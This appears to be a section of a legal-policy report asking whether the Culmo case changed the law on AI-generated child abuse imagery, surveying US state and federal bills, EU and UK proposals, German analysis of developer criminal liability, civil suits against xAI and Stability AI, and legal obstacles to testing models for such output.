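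## Has the case changed the law on AI-generated abuse imagery?

The Culmo case does not appear to have changed the law. No statute, bill, congressional hearing or court ruling appears to cite it, although a passing mention in testimony would be easy to miss. Outside the press, its clearest use is as an example in Thorn's 2024 paper.

Lawmakers had also started work before the public knew about Culmo's AI images, which Forbes reported in August 2024. The U.S. House of Representatives (2024) held a hearing on deepfakes on 12 March 2024, with a senior NCMEC official among the witnesses. A House bill to set up an expert commission on AI and child exploitation followed a month later, according to a legal review by Childlight (2025), a child-safety research institute.

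The case is a weak argument for a new law because existing law was enough to convict Culmo.

New criminal laws can't punish earlier conduct, so none passed since Culmo's arrest in September 2023 could have applied to him. A separate question is which of the new measures would have mattered if they had been in force while he was offending.

### Images that show no real child

In Florida, where Culmo lived, a new state law made it a felony from 1 July 2024 to create or possess realistic generated images of children who do not exist. Childlight lists Florida among 15 states that prohibit both morphed images and sufficiently realistic synthetic ones. It found that another 14 states prohibited only morphed images of actual children, and that 13 did not appear to criminalise AI-generated CSAM at all. The count is rough, since New York, for example, is among the 13 but also on a list of states whose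 laws might be broad enough to cover such material.

Florida prosecutors charge generated images separately. In March 2025 they secured a 10-year sentence for a man who had admitted possessing both CSAM and AI-generated material (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Secures 10-Year Prison Sentence for Predator*, 2025). If Florida had passed a law of this kind earlier, it could have charged Culmo for any of his AI images that showed no real child. This would have made little practical difference, given the length of his federal sentence.

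Maine, one of the 13, has considered a bill on AI images that "appear to depict" a minor. Police chiefs, prosecutors and the attorney general's office supported it, News From The States reported, but the state's association of criminal defence lawyers called it "dangerously overbroad". The lawyers cited the Supreme Court's 2002 decision and warned that the definition could cover art that is not obscene and exploits no child. Their argument is good for wholly synthetic images but much weaker for morphed ones, which the 2002 decision did not address.

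Experts disagree about whether federal law has a gap. In October 2024 Ross Goldman, of the Justice Department's child exploitation section, said the law had "no gaps", according to Communications Daily's *DOJ Official* (2024). Childlight found a gap in how it covers imagery of purely fictitious children. Goldman was right about conduct like Culmo's, but his claim has looked too broad since the *Anderegg* ruling on possession at home. Congress can't simply pass a law to fix that problem, because the ruling rests on the First Amendment.

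Supporters of the federal ENFORCE Act want the law to treat abuse imagery made with AI as seriously as other abuse imagery. The act was still a bill in December 2025, when Thorn's *The ENFORCE Act* (2025) argued for it. Tougher penalties might matter for someone whose only offence was making AI images, but not for Culmo.

The European Union is also revising its rules. Its 2011 directive already covers realistic images, so it would probably have reached morphed photographs like Culmo's. In 2024 the European Commission proposed a replacement that explicitly covers AI-generated material. It was still a proposal in March 2025, when Kokolaki and Fragopoulou (2025) reviewed the law in *Unveiling AI's Threats to Child Protection*. The European Parliament adopted its position that June, and negotiations with national governments followed. Even after the two sides agree, the directive will take effect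 mainly through laws that each country passes.

### Removing and reporting images

The most prominent new federal law is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, three days before prosecutors announced Culmo's sentence. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of identifiable people, including AI fakes, without their consent. Publishing such an image of a minor carries up to three years in prison. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request.

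The bill's sponsors introduced it in June 2024 and campaigned with teenagers whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them. In research by Thorn, one in eight teenagers said they knew someone who had been targeted with an AI deepfake. A teenager usually finds out about the picture and can ask a platform to delete it, whereas the families at Disney World may never know, and the operators of a dark web site that exists to circulate CSAM won't honour a removal request. The bill's criminal penalty would also have added little, because the morphed-image count that Culmo admitted has a much higher maximum penalty and does not require publication.

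Other measures are meant to bring more cases to police attention. Federal law already requires internet companies to report CSAM they know about, and the REPORT Act of 2024 extended that duty to planned or imminent offences. Childlight points out that the duty covers only material with real children. This limit probably made no difference in Culmo's case, because no company monitors what someone generates on a home computer.

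A 2025 Pennsylvania bill would require teachers, health workers, clergy and others who must report suspected child abuse to report AI-generated abuse material too, according to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania bill seeks to close ‘loophole’ for AI-generated child sexual abuse materials* (2025). Such a rule helps when a child or parent confides in one of these people. Nothing on the public record suggests that anyone in those jobs knew about Culmo's AI images.

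### Tools made for abuse

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill goes further by targeting the software. Possessing, making or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to produce CSAM would carry up to five years in prison. The bill was still before the House of Lords at the end of 2025 and may since have become law.

An offence like this lets police act when they find the tool, even if they find no images. But it covers only tools built or altered for abuse, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, as Runway released it, is a general-purpose program. Culmo would have committed the offence only if he had used a version adapted for abuse, and the press reports don't say whether he did.

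Minnesota has banned "nudification" tools, which make nude or sexual images from ordinary photographs. Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal judge to halt the ban. The judge refused, finding that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. The ban stays in place while the case continues, but the ruling doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

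### When is a developer or host liable?

A general-purpose model raises a harder problem, because its developer can point out that most people use it lawfully. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem under German law. For the paper, two cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars separately assessed invented scenarios, then resolved their disagreements.

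They concluded that the user is the main offender, but that a developer, a researcher or the head of a company could be guilty of aiding the crime. A prosecutor would have to show that the person at least recognised the risk and accepted it, so carelessness is not enough. Companies themselves can't be criminally liable in Germany.

A conviction is unlikely if the developer's safeguards were state of the art, but a court could infer from missing or outdated safeguards that the developer had accepted the risk. For a downloadable model, the relevant standard is the one on the day the user downloads it, which may be years after its release. On this reading, a German court could have applied 2024 standards to a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 downloaded in mid-2024, even though the model was released in 2022. The developer of an old model would have to keep improving it or withdraw it.

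If someone else has modified the model, that person is mainly responsible, though the original developer may still be liable. Germany can prosecute CSAM offences committed anywhere, so moving the servers abroad doesn't prevent prosecution.

No court has yet tested this analysis, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no criminal case pending against a provider of generative AI. In the United States, the main challenge so far has been civil lawsuits.

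In March 2026 two law firms filed a class action in California against xAI. One of them, Lieff Cabraser (2026), said xAI had knowingly designed and profited from a tool that could make sexual images of real children. In July the lawyers added Stability AI as a defendant. They allege that Stability AI trained early models on data containing CSAM and removed stronger protections after a safer version proved unpopular. The suit relies on federal trafficking law, state law and Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of CSAM offences sue. The plaintiffs seek damages and better safeguards.

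Some evidence supports the lawyers' claim about Stability AI. According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), academic researchers found that Stable Diffusion 2, which the company had trained on filtered data, was much less popular than the models before and after it. A later model produced a higher proportion of explicit content. But users may have disliked version 2 for other reasons, and explicit content is not the same as CSAM. Stability AI told NPR that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong". SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) did not respond.

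The plaintiffs also accuse xAI of sending NCMEC reports that police couldn't use. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser say that by early 2026, NCMEC had found 90% of the company's reports impossible to act on because they lacked the information needed to trace the user. A report from xAI employees did lead to an arrest in the Broward County case, but if the 90% figure is right, xAI was mostly wasting the main safety advantage of a hosted model.

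The proposed class in the suit against Stability AI covers people in the United States whose childhood images were sexualised through apps built on the company's models. The children Culmo reportedly photographed probably would not qualify. Runway released the model version he reportedly used, and it is unclear whether he used the kind of app the suit describes.

The companies may invoke section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. When Childlight reviewed the law, courts had not decided whether it covers the output of generative AI. They have denied protection to services that materially contributed to unlawful content. A company whose model generates the image seems to contribute much more than a forum that displays it, but the user supplies the photograph and the request. Two bills, EARN IT and STOP CSAM, would have made it easier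 to sue the companies. The versions Childlight reviewed lapsed when the congressional term ended in January 2025, and senators reintroduced STOP CSAM later that year.

State officials are also taking action against the companies. *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (Scripps News, 23 November 2026) reported that two Democratic attorneys general were suing several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images. In Florida, Attorney General James Uthmeier has accused the AI image service A2E of generating sexually explicit pictures of children. The company says it has been "cooperating with law enforcement", according to *AI company accused of generating child porn* (Waagmeester, 2026). That doesn't really answer the accusation, since a company can cooperate with police and still have had poor safeguards.

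Uthmeier also wants criminal penalties for companies whose AI products help people commit crimes. His proposal would apply to companies with "practical control" over a model's design, training, deployment and safety settings, and it includes fines, payments to victims and suspension from doing business in the state, according to WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). A company hosting an AI service fits the "practical control" description much better than the developer of a model running on someone else's computer. Lawmakers can't take up the proposal before March 2027 unless the governor or legislature calls a special session. CBS News reported that Uthmeier had cited a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and chatbots that encouraged suicide, so even in Culmo's home state, the push for new law seems to have come from other cases.

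### The cost to research and safety testing

According to the German analysis, a ban on CSAM in a model's terms of use gives the developer no protection, and prosecutors could cite it as proof that the developer foresaw the misuse. Cautious lawyers might therefore advise developers to write down as little as possible about the risks, which is the opposite of what child-safety groups want.

Researchers often publish a model so that others can check their results, and they may put it in a permanent archive, where they can't change it later. A large company can afford to keep updating its safeguards, but a university group whose funding has run out probably can't. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues accept that the law might unintentionally criminalise sharing open-weight models, and they suggest that lawmakers ease the requirements for low-risk uses. For realistic image generators, they still recommend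 stricter data cleaning, staged releases and archives that allow removal.

In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because customers of the internet provider had accessed CSAM. A higher court overturned the conviction, but providers did not get clear rules until 2007. If AI developers faced a similarly long period of legal uncertainty, small ones would be the first to give up.

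The most awkward objection to strict liability is that it would punish developers for failures they could not lawfully test for. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, warned that even models sold to the general public may produce CSAM, perhaps inadvertently. Developers could check by trying to generate it, but a tester who succeeds may have committed a crime. As of 2025, US federal law had no general exemption for this work.

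British ministers proposed a way round this in November 2025, in an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. It would let the government authorise AI developers and child-safety organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether a model can produce CSAM. This is a sensible exception, provided the government keeps the list of testers short and controls what happens to anything they generate. Testing would be most useful before release, while the developer can still fix the model or decide not to publish it.
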